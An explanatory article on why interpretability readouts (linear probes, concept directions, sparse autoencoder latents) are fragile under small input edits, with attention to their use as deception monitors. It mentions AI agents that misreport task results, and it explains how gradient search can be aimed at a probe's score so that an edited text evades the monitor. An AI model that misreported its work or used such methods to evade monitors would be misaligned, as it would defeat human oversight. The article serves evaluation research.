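# Adversarial fragility of interpretability features and probes

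## What sparse autoencoders, probes and concept directions read, and how small changes affect them

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. They often conclude that a language model is representing a particular concept at some point in its reply, such as deception, the French language or a particular city. Many of these conclusions come from linear probes, concept directions and sparse autoencoders. These tools attract interest as safety monitors because a model's internal numbers might reveal something that doesn't appear in its text. But a change to the input that a human reader would barely notice can reverse the result. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer affects how far auditors can rely on these tools.

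### Activations and three ways of reading them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector called the activation, written h, for every token position. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, h contains 4,096 numbers. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so researchers apply a readout, which is any function that turns h into a statement about a concept.

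The simplest readout is the linear probe:

s = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and summing the products, and b is a constant. A score s above some threshold counts as a detection. To get w and b, a researcher collects inputs with and without the property of interest, runs them through the model, records the activations and fits a linear classifier to separate the two groups, leaving the model unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate on test images fell almost steadily from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% near the top of the network.

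In the same paper, probes did well on a small digit-recognition network before it had been trained. Passing the images through layers of random weights reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore shows that a linear classifier can extract the information at that layer, but it doesn't show whether the network uses it.

Probes of this kind now serve as lie detectors for language models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used them to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments. Their best accuracy exceeded 90%, but accuracy was at chance level in the smallest models they tested. What such a probe detects depends heavily on its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares linear probes trained on as many as 129,776 responses and as few as two, a yes and a no to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" It also notes that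 some probes described as deception detectors have in effect learned to detect lies.

A concept direction comes out of nearly the same procedure. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained a linear classifier to tell activations of, say, striped objects from activations of random images. The boundary between the two groups is a flat surface (a hyperplane), and the concept direction is the line at right angles to it:

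v = w / ‖w‖

where w holds the classifier's weights and ‖w‖ is its length. Mathematically this is the probe's weight vector, rescaled. The difference lies in the use. Kim and colleagues asked how fast a network's score for "zebra" rises when one pushes the activation a little way along v, and took the answer as a measure of how much stripes matter to zebras. They also pointed out that any set of images will yield a direction, including a set chosen at random, so they refitted each direction against typically 500 different batches of random images and kept only those whose results were consistent. Nor need there be just one direction per concept. Boxo and colleagues found a direction for deception, removed it from the activations, trained again and found another, and so on for between 20 and nearly 100 directions depending on the model. (Researchers have also attacked concept directions on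 purpose, which a later section takes up.)

Probes and concept directions need someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns at the same time:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, turns h into a long list z that is almost entirely zeros. The decoder, on the second, uses z to build ĥ, an approximation of the original activation. Each entry of z is a latent, and a latent is active when its value is above zero. The function φ makes z sparse. Two common choices are ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) uses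 a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for one layer of Google's Gemma2-9B. A person or another language model labels a latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active and writing a short description.

Each row of W_enc is a list of weights, so the encoder first computes a linear score w · h + b for each latent, just as a probe does, and then applies φ. With ReLU, a latent is active when its score is positive. With TopK, the score must also be among the k highest, so a latent can switch off because other latents' scores rose. Sparse autoencoders, probes and concept directions therefore all share any weakness of linear scores.

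### Searching for the worst small change

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, found by search, that alters a classifier's output but not the correct answer. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses the formal definition that x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier treats x and x′ differently and the size of the perturbation δ stays within a limit ε. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel separately, so no pixel may change by more than ε.

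The search relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss with respect to the input gives, for every coordinate, the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate rises. (The loss is a number that is large when the classifier is wrong.) Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed moving every coordinate by its full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

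x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

J is the loss, ∇ₓ J is its gradient, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each coordinate. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, this single perturbation changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet assigned to a photograph.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the iterated version standard. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

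xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L))

L is again the loss, and Π is projection, which moves any coordinate past the limit to the nearest permitted value. FGSM is the special case of a single step. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This remains a conjecture, and they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

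The loss J in these formulas need not depend on the model's answer. To evade a probe, an attacker can replace J with −s, where s is the probe's score, and backpropagate the gradient through the activation to the input. The same method works for a latent's score before φ is applied. The techniques that researchers developed against image classifiers therefore apply to readouts almost unchanged.

### Why many tiny changes add up

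A linear score with a continuous input shows where the sensitivity comes from. Suppose the input has 1,000 coordinates and each weight is either +0.0316 or −0.0316, which is 1/√1000 in size, so the weight vector has length one. Each coordinate can move by at most 0.05.

Suppose an attacker moves each coordinate in the direction of its weight's sign. Every product of weight and change is then positive, and the score rises by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.0316, or about 1.58. If the directions are random instead, most of the products cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.05 × 0.0316 × √1000, or about 0.05. The attacker's perturbation has about 32 times the effect of the random one, though both are the same size in every coordinate.

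Whether 1.58 is a large shift depends on how much the score normally varies. If the coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the score also has a standard deviation of 1, so the attack shifts it by 1.58 standard deviations while moving each coordinate by only 0.05. The gap between aligned and random changes grows with dimension. With a million coordinates, and the weights scaled down to 0.001 to match, the aligned change shifts the score by 50, while the random one still shifts it by about 0.05.

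Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first version of this argument and concluded that the effect grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected the rate. Networks with more inputs have smaller weights, roughly 1/√d for d inputs, so the effect grows as √d, as in the figures above.

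Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, raised the model's error from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits. They also trained a non-linear network on images with random noise of the same size. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a similar network without such training and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial images. Robustness to random noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness to a chosen perturbation, which matters for any readout that its developers have checked only against noise.

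Researchers disagree about how far the linear explanation extends to deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction does. It concludes that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient alone closely matched the damage that attacks did in practice. Both findings could hold, since a path may cross many regions with similar slopes. For readouts, the linear calculation is exact for the last step, from activation to linear score, but only approximate for everything between the input and the activation.

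### Small changes to text

Text cannot be changed in steps of 0.05, because each token is one item from a fixed vocabulary and no token lies halfway between "doctor" and "nurse". The natural measure of a change's size is therefore the number of edits, meaning the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Li and colleagues allowed their attack to replace one token or add one at the end. Gradients can still help identify promising replacements, but the search must then run each candidate through the model to find its actual effect.

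A small number of edits to a text is no evidence that its meaning has survived. Inserting "not" into "the patient is allergic to penicillin" reverses the meaning with one edit, while a full paraphrase that preserves it may take ten. Images mostly avoid this problem, because a pixel change of 0.007 cannot turn a cat into a dog. Li and colleagues assume that edit distance is roughly proportional to distance in meaning, and defend this as a practical stand-in. The assumption is convenient but cannot be right in general.

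People have to check whether an attack has preserved a text's meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 participants film and service reviews that nine published attacks had altered. Participants put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original label. They also mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Participants correctly labelled 87.5% of the texts from one attack but only 55.4% from the two worst, which is close to chance when the choice is between positive and negative. The wording of the question matters too. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that judges should say whether the change preserves the meaning, not whether the two texts are "similar", because sentences that differ by a word can look similar and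 mean different things.

Human judges are slow and expensive, so newer work often uses a language model to judge whether two texts have the same meaning. For *perturber*, a library of 68 text perturbations from IBM Research, Tran (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of texts. The model accepted every pair in which only formatting, padding or surface conventions such as quotation marks had changed, and 74% of those with word-level noise such as typos and synonyms. Its verdicts were only weakly related to edit distance (a rank correlation of −0.37), which is further reason to measure edit distance and change in meaning separately. It also wrongly accepted a pair in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

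### Readout, behaviour and meaning

Tran also gives a dozen cases in which a language model answers a multiple-choice science question correctly, then ranks a wrong answer highest after a harmless edit such as doubling a space. The cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a model's behaviour can change when the meaning of its input has not. A readout on such a model might change as well, and it would be odd to count that as a fault in the readout.

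Any experiment on fragile readouts has to test separately whether the readout changed, whether the model's behaviour changed, and whether the meaning changed for a person. Different combinations of these results call for quite different conclusions.

| Readout | Behaviour | Meaning | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | Same | The readout depends on something that matters neither to people nor to the model's answer |
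| Changed | Changed | Same | The model is fragile, and the readout may be accurate |
| Same | Changed | Same | The readout missed a change that mattered |
| Changed | Either | Changed | No evidence of fragility, since a good readout ought to change |

The case in the first row is the most serious problem for the tools, and also the hardest to establish, because "same behaviour" generally means the same answer on whatever the experimenters measured, and a model can reach the same answer through different internal computations.

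### How good a detector is on average, and at the threshold

To judge whether an attack breaks a detector, one must first know how well the detector works without the attack. The usual measure is the AUC (also AUROC), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An advantage of the AUC is that it doesn't depend on a threshold, but this is also a weakness, because anyone who runs a monitor must pick one. Harmless cases usually far outnumber harmful ones. A monitor that checks a million harmless messages a day and raises a false alarm on 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms daily, more than many operators could tolerate. A second measure is therefore the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of true cases the detector catches when its threshold lets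 1% of harmless cases raise an alarm.

A probe can have a high AUC and still miss most deceptive records when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on records of AI agents that had carried out everyday tasks and sometimes misreported the results. The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive records, or 7 out of 37. It caught 56.8% at a 2% rate and all of them at 5%. Most deceptive records scored above nearly all the harmless material, but a small fraction of the harmless material scored higher still, and a strict threshold has to exclude that fraction.

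Even the 18.9% makes the probe look somewhat better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn of the agent's work but detections per whole record, and their records averaged 16 turns. If each turn carried an independent 1% risk of a false alarm, about 15% of entirely honest records of that length would trigger at least one. Turns within a record are surely not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be as low as 1%.

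Both measures are averages over a test set in which no one has tried to fool the detector. A probe could therefore have an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary data even if a well-chosen edit could move almost any single case across its threshold.

### An earlier argument about stability

The demand for stable interpretability tools predates sparse autoencoders. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argued that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. They were writing about methods that score how much each pixel or input feature contributed to a prediction, and they gave two reasons. First, an explanation that is valid for one input should stay roughly the same for nearby inputs. Second, if someone uses the explanation as a simple substitute for the model, to predict what it will do with nearby inputs, that substitute should not change from one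 input to the next.

They measured stability by searching a small neighbourhood of each input for the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input. In one case, the classifier assigned "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the perturbation and 0.7307 after it. The two images looked the same, but their explanations were very different. This case matches the first row of the table above, or comes close to it. The nearly equal probabilities make it plausible that the classifier treated both images alike, but do not prove it.

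Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answered that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model wants to see every influence on the output, including noise that the model wrongly relies on, and should accept an explanation that is unstable when the model is. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon being modelled needs the stable influences, and may need explanations that are more stable than the model. An auditor who asks whether a model represents deception has some of both purposes, which is one reason the cause of the instability matters.

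There are four competing explanations for this fragility. The first is that the tools pick up non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary data but that people do not use, so a small change can reverse the pattern without changing the meaning. The second is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Their directions overlap, so a change to some concepts disturbs the readouts of others. The third is that the reading tool is at fault because its dictionary or threshold turns a slight shift in the activation into a different result. Better training or filtering might then fix the problem. The fourth is that the model's own representation is shallow and follows the wording more than the meaning, in which case the tool is accurately reading an unstable representation.

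## The view that these tools pick up patterns people do not use

The idea of non-robust features comes from work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples work by reversing patterns that do predict the right answer. Many researchers had previously treated these examples as accidents, caused by the number of pixels or by chance patterns in the training set. Training for accuracy alone rewards any predictive pattern, so a faint texture that people never notice counts as much as a tail or a pair of ears. If the same is true of probes and latents, a readout labelled "deception" may respond to something that accompanies deception in ordinary text but that no reader would call deceptive.

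### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1. The feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, where E means the average over the data. In words, f(x) tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1. The feature is γ-robustly useful if a correlation remains after an attacker has changed every input in the worst permitted way:

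E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero. The minimum runs over all perturbations δ within the size limit. A useful but non-robust feature has a correlation clearly above zero on ordinary data and a negative one under attack.

A feature can be both highly predictive and fragile, as a made-up example with two measurements of each input shows. The first measurement averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. The sign of the second gives the right class about 98% of the time, and the sign of the first only 84%. After scaling, the second has a correlation of 0.89 with the label, and the first 0.71. If an attacker then moves each measurement by 0.2 toward the opposite class, the first keeps a correlation of 0.57, while the second drops to −0.89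 because its average in each class has crossed zero.

Ordinary training favours the fragile measurement. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simplified problem in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. The most accurate classifier for this problem weights each independent measurement by its class average divided by its variance, so the weights in the example are 1 and 40. A typical positive case scores 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and an attack that lowers both measurements by 0.2 reduces the score to 0.8 − 40 × 0.1 = −3.2. A person might regard 0.2 as an equally small change to both measurements, but for the second it is four standard deviations. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to this mismatch between the distance people have in mind and the distances that matter in the data.

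### Filtering the features out, and training on nothing else

All the original evidence comes from image models of 2019. To find out whether non-robust features cause vulnerability in practice, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a classifier on attacked images to make it robust. For each training photograph, they then picked another at random and adjusted its pixels until both gave nearly the same activation in the robust classifier's last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted image the first photograph's label. The adjusted image should contain the features that the robust classifier uses, and whatever remains of the random photograph is unrelated to the label.

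They then trained a new classifier on the adjusted images, without using attacks in training, and tested it on the untouched test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in place of the robust one. The attack sizes below are the straight-line length of the whole change to an image, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under attack of size 0.25 | Under attack of size 0.5 |
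|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| On attacked images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered through the robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered through the standard classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.49% to 48.20%. The control did not improve, so the rebuilding procedure alone doesn't explain the gain. Accuracy was still far below that achieved by training on attacked images.

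The better-known experiment instead removes the useful visible features. Ilyas and colleagues took a training image, picked a target class, perturbed the image until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. A picture might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat" and a perturbation too faint to see. They trained a new classifier on only these pictures and tested it on clean images with correct labels. When they picked the targets at random, the new classifier got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on photographs of nine groups of animals from the larger ImageNet collection.

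Some of that success may come from visible features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics, that these features can leak into the result. Because the labels are random, robust features start out uncorrelated with them, so even a slight push towards "cat" gives the new classifier something to learn. The leak could be considerable, since the new classifier still reached 25.2% accuracy when Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust classifier, which should flip few non-robust features.

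A stricter version excludes this possibility by shifting every label one step along a fixed list, so that all dogs become frogs and all frogs become horses. Any classifier that relies on visible features will then learn to call a dog a frog. In fact the new classifier gave the true class for 43.7% of clean test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. With perturbations from a robust classifier, the figures reversed to 5.8% and 65.5%. The invisible patterns were therefore enough to classify ordinary images, even with the visible ones pointing to the wrong answer. (Superposition offers a rival account of this result, which the next section takes up.)

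The finding has also held for medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label version on five sets of them. Classifiers trained only on the mislabelled images scored 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. These scores are balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Leakage may account for part of the result, since the targets were random.

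Mouton and colleagues also measured how reliance on these patterns affects accuracy. Training on attacked images, which discourages this reliance, lowered accuracy on tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when they degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar effects, the same training raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78%. It improved accuracy on degraded images in four of the five datasets. Patterns that help on familiar data can therefore fail under ordinary changes in image quality, even without an attacker. The images were only 32 pixels square and the corruptions were artificial, so the size of the effect in a hospital is unknown.

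Ilyas and colleagues argued that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A faithful explanation has to include patterns that help drive the model's answers but mean nothing to a human reader. They added that methods which force explanations to look tidy hide predictive features, and that developers need to address the problem in training. They inferred this from their results and did not test it. Their argument also assumes that people could never learn to understand these patterns, an assumption that later work disputes.

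### From classifiers to probes and latents

Attacks on image classifiers are relevant to probes because the last layer of these classifiers computes a weighted sum of the activation beneath it, as a linear probe does. Every successful attack on such a classifier is therefore also an attack on a linear readout. However, the classifier's lower layers were trained to support that readout, whereas researchers fit a probe to a model that was trained for another purpose.

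Fitting a probe gives weight to directions in activation space that correlate with the label on the training examples. The usual procedure does not check whether the correlation would survive a small change to the input. The example with weights of 1 and 40 applies here too, with two coordinates of an activation in place of two measurements. If the activations contain a fragile but predictive pattern, the probe will very probably use it.

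The claim that a language model's activations contain such patterns for a property like deception is an inference. Ilyas and colleagues found them in networks trained to predict the same labels that the patterns predict. A model trained to predict text may never have computed equivalent patterns, or may have discarded them before the layer that the probe reads. Even if fragile patterns are present, an edit can flip the probe's score only if they outweigh the more robust ones, and showing that they do requires an attack.

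Text also blurs the distinction, which is clear for images, between a useful non-robust feature and an accident of the dataset. Suppose the deceptive replies in a probe's training set contain the word "certainly" more often than the honest ones. The word is a useful non-robust feature only if this pattern holds for deceptive replies in general, so that it also predicts deception in fresh text. The pattern might instead be an accident of how someone wrote those examples, but a probe fitted to a small dataset will use it either way.

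The argument is different for sparse autoencoders because they are trained without labels, and a latent is linked to a concept only when it is described afterwards. In the usual automated procedure, a language model writes the description and then uses it to predict the latent's activity on further texts. The description is scored by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. This score measures usefulness in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, but the test includes no worst-case perturbation. A latent that tracks a fragile pattern correlated with the concept could therefore still score highly.

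The 2019 attacks on image classifiers changed the classifier's answer, so they showed models relying on non-robust features. A readout, however, can change while the model's answer stays the same. Explaining this by non-robust features requires supposing that the probe uses a fragile pattern that the model does not use, at least for the answer that the experimenters measured. This is quite possible, since even a network with random weights can contain information that a probe extracts, but the mislabelled-data experiment provides no direct evidence for it.

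### Human concepts, other concepts, and coffins

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) allows for a single network to use both patterns that people use and patterns that they do not. A network that tells sweaters from shoes might use the shape that defines each object, or likely signs that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces. It might also use a texture that is a reliable sign of sweaters but that people ignore, or a background colour that happens to go with sweaters in only one dataset.

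Freiesleben finds evidence for most of these. Developers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks with little extra data, which would be hard to explain if the network had learned only accidental patterns in one dataset. Concept directions indicate that networks learn some human concepts, since image classifiers depend on colour when they recognise fire engines. Adversarial examples are evidence against the idea that networks learn all human concepts and no others. He concludes that networks probably learn some of each, and speculates that people use only a small share of the useful concepts that exist.

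He also points out that concept directions cannot settle the proportions, because the method can only return concepts that people already have. Even then, a direction may represent something other than its label. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the example set, the direction labelled "basketball" may represent "orange" instead. Any probe can have the same flaw, and a high AUC on similar examples wouldn't reveal it.

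Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. That part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it must change the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) applied both conditions to latents in Llama 3.1 8B. It used a public set of sparse autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, each with about 32,000 latents. Another language model had already labeled the latents. To test the second condition, the researchers steered the model by raising or lowering a latent's value while the model wrote.

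Some latents behaved as their labels described. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Increasing its activation made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. Latents for regret, hypothetical phrases such as "would have", and lists also matched their labels.

A latent in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it was active on the token "coff", whether that token began "coffee" or "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues pushed its activation down and asked the model to continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The steering result was therefore consistent with the latent's activations but not with its label. Another latent, labelled "Morocco", was also active on "morsel" and "morals". A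 third, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself. A fourth had a label about climate change but was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

These latents follow patterns that people would not use to recognise coffee or Morocco, as the non-robust view predicts. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples don't give a failure rate, and they did not search for adversarial inputs. Replacing "coffee" with "coffin" changes the meaning of a sentence, but the readout stays on. This is a false alarm, which is a different failure from a readout that flips when the meaning has stayed the same. A simpler explanation is that the latent is a good detector of the token "coff" with the wrong label. Ronge and colleagues themselves say that a mismatch may come from the latent, its label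 or the steering.

A better label would help only if someone noticed the problem. In ordinary text, "coff" usually begins "coffee", so a test on randomly chosen passages might reveal little wrong. Labels were also a poor guide to differences between latents. Five latents in layer 18 had labels about coffee, but when Ronge and colleagues tested words chosen to suit each label, the responses did not distinguish the five. An auditor who picks a latent by its label is therefore relying on a correlation they have not checked.

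### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Some adversarial examples do not exploit predictive patterns, as Nakkiran (2019) showed by building such examples in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained a target classifier and ten others on the same task. At each step of the attack, he changed the image to push the target towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the correct one. This should prevent the attack from using any pattern that all the classifiers share, so that it exploits only errors specific to the target.

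These images, with no pixel changed by more than 8/255, fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained classifier gave the same wrong answer in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A classifier trained on his special images gave the true class for 2.5% of clean images and the shifted class for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible features alone. Training on his ordinary PGD images gave 23.7% and 40.4%, a much weaker result than the original 43.7% and 16.2%. Since 23.7% is well above guessing, the classifier still learned useful non-robust features from the PGD images, but how strongly a network prefers such features evidently depends on the attack and the training set-up.

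He also constructed a problem in which fragility comes from overfitting. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Yet a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. A probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred noisy labels could be fragile for the same reason. In that case, reducing overfitting would fix the problem, and patterns people do not use would not be needed to explain it.

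Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing the bugs won't remove the vulnerability. They also noted that Nakkiran's images did not transfer to other classifiers, and that a new classifier trained on the images learned nothing from them. This fits their view that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns.

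To test this view on probes, a researcher could train several probes for one concept on separate sets of examples, then edit a text to fool one of them. If the edited text fools only that probe, the errors are probably specific to that probe, and averaging several probes might help. If it fools all of them, the probes share a weakness. This would not prove that they rely on a non-robust feature, because probes that read the same model also share any interference in its activations.

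Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. He argued that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. One can be made by adding a term to the robust feature that is zero on every natural image but varies sharply very close to those images. The result satisfies the definition but reveals nothing about the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their framework allows such mixtures, but they answer the objection well with their shifted-label experiment. If the attack had reversed only the useless term of a mixture, the new classifier would have tied the robust part to the wrong label and failed on clean images, but it succeeded on them. The evidence for useful non-robust features therefore rests on that experiment rather than on the definition. A successful attack on a probe does not show that the probe uses such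 a feature unless the pattern the attack reverses is also shown to predict the concept in fresh text.

### How useful, and how foreign, the patterns are

The usefulness of non-robust features may depend on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested these features in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features that had worked well for classification with labels were of little use there, while robust features carried over well. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are less useful than robust ones and call them shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that self-supervised networks trained on robust features remained largely fragile under strong attacks, so filtering the data does not generally prevent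 fragility.

Language models get most of their training by predicting text without human labels, so this objection weakens the assumption that their activations are full of the fragile patterns seen in image classifiers. The objection applies less to probes, because fitting a probe is supervised learning on labels, the setting in which such patterns proved useful. Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, so on this evidence the argument from non-robust features applies less strongly to them. That conclusion is tentative because the experiments concerned images.

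The patterns may also be more familiar to people than they look. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On its own, such a piece looks like noise, and a slight perturbation can imitate or erase it. They call this entanglement, and contrast it with non-robust features that respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to anything visible.

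Springer and colleagues tested whether robust and non-robust features are entangled by combining the two methods of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a classifier on mislabelled images, so that only non-robust features were useful to it, and tested it on images filtered so that only robust features were. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier should have scored no better than chance. It scored between 21% and 24% on CIFAR-10 images filtered through robust classifiers, where chance is 10%, and between 24% and 32% on nine groups of animals, where chance is 11%. In a stricter version with shifted labels, it still scored 22% to 24% on the animal images, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. Springer and colleagues regard the stricter figures as a lower bound, because the robust features in that version push the classifier towards the wrong answer. The evidence for entanglement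 is fairly good for the animal images but weak for CIFAR-10.

If they are right, a fragile readout may still be about the concept in its label. The latent that is active on "coff" looks like a textual counterpart of the whiskers, since it responds to a fragment of the word regardless of the rest. A person also uses the fragment, but only together with the surrounding letters and sentence. Freiesleben makes a similar complaint about the well-known adversarial image of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. The animal's shape should outweigh any gibbon-like texture in the image. On this account, the network or probe gives cues the wrong weight, but people may still be able to understand the cues themselves.

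Philosophers have asked whether such patterns count as knowledge. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, read the results of Ilyas and colleagues as challenging the view that networks merely overfit noise. Networks may be detecting real, predictive properties of the data that people cannot perceive. But a pattern can also be predictive because of how an instrument or procedure produced the data, as when lens flare indicates that a photograph was taken towards the sun. Buckner called for a systematic theory of such artefacts to help researchers decide when to trust a network's strange patterns.

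A fragile deception probe may be detecting a real sign of deception that people overlook. If so, it could still be worth using on text that nobody has tampered with, much as the fragile patterns in tissue slides improved accuracy on familiar images. If it is instead detecting an artefact of how its training examples were written, it may fail on text from another source. In both cases, someone who wants to evade the probe can reverse the pattern without changing what the text says.

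## The view that human concepts interfere because they share directions

Ilyas and colleagues trace fragility to patterns in the data, but superposition is another possible explanation. A network might use only concepts that people recognise, such as whiskers or legal vocabulary, and still be fragile because it stores them in overlapping directions. Each concept then slightly changes the readouts of others, and an attacker can make many of these small changes add up.

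### Storing more concepts than there are dimensions

A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions that are all at right angles. If small overlaps are acceptable, many more directions fit, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks that exploit this. Each network receives a list x with one number per concept, compresses it into a shorter activation h, and tries to rebuild the list:

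h = W x

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores concept i. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five concepts of varying importance. When the concepts were usually present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

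To see how overlap affects a readout, write the activation as a sum of M concept directions, each of length one:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

Here a_i is the strength with which concept i is present. A readout of concept j takes the dot product of h with v_j. Since v_j · v_j = 1, this gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i)

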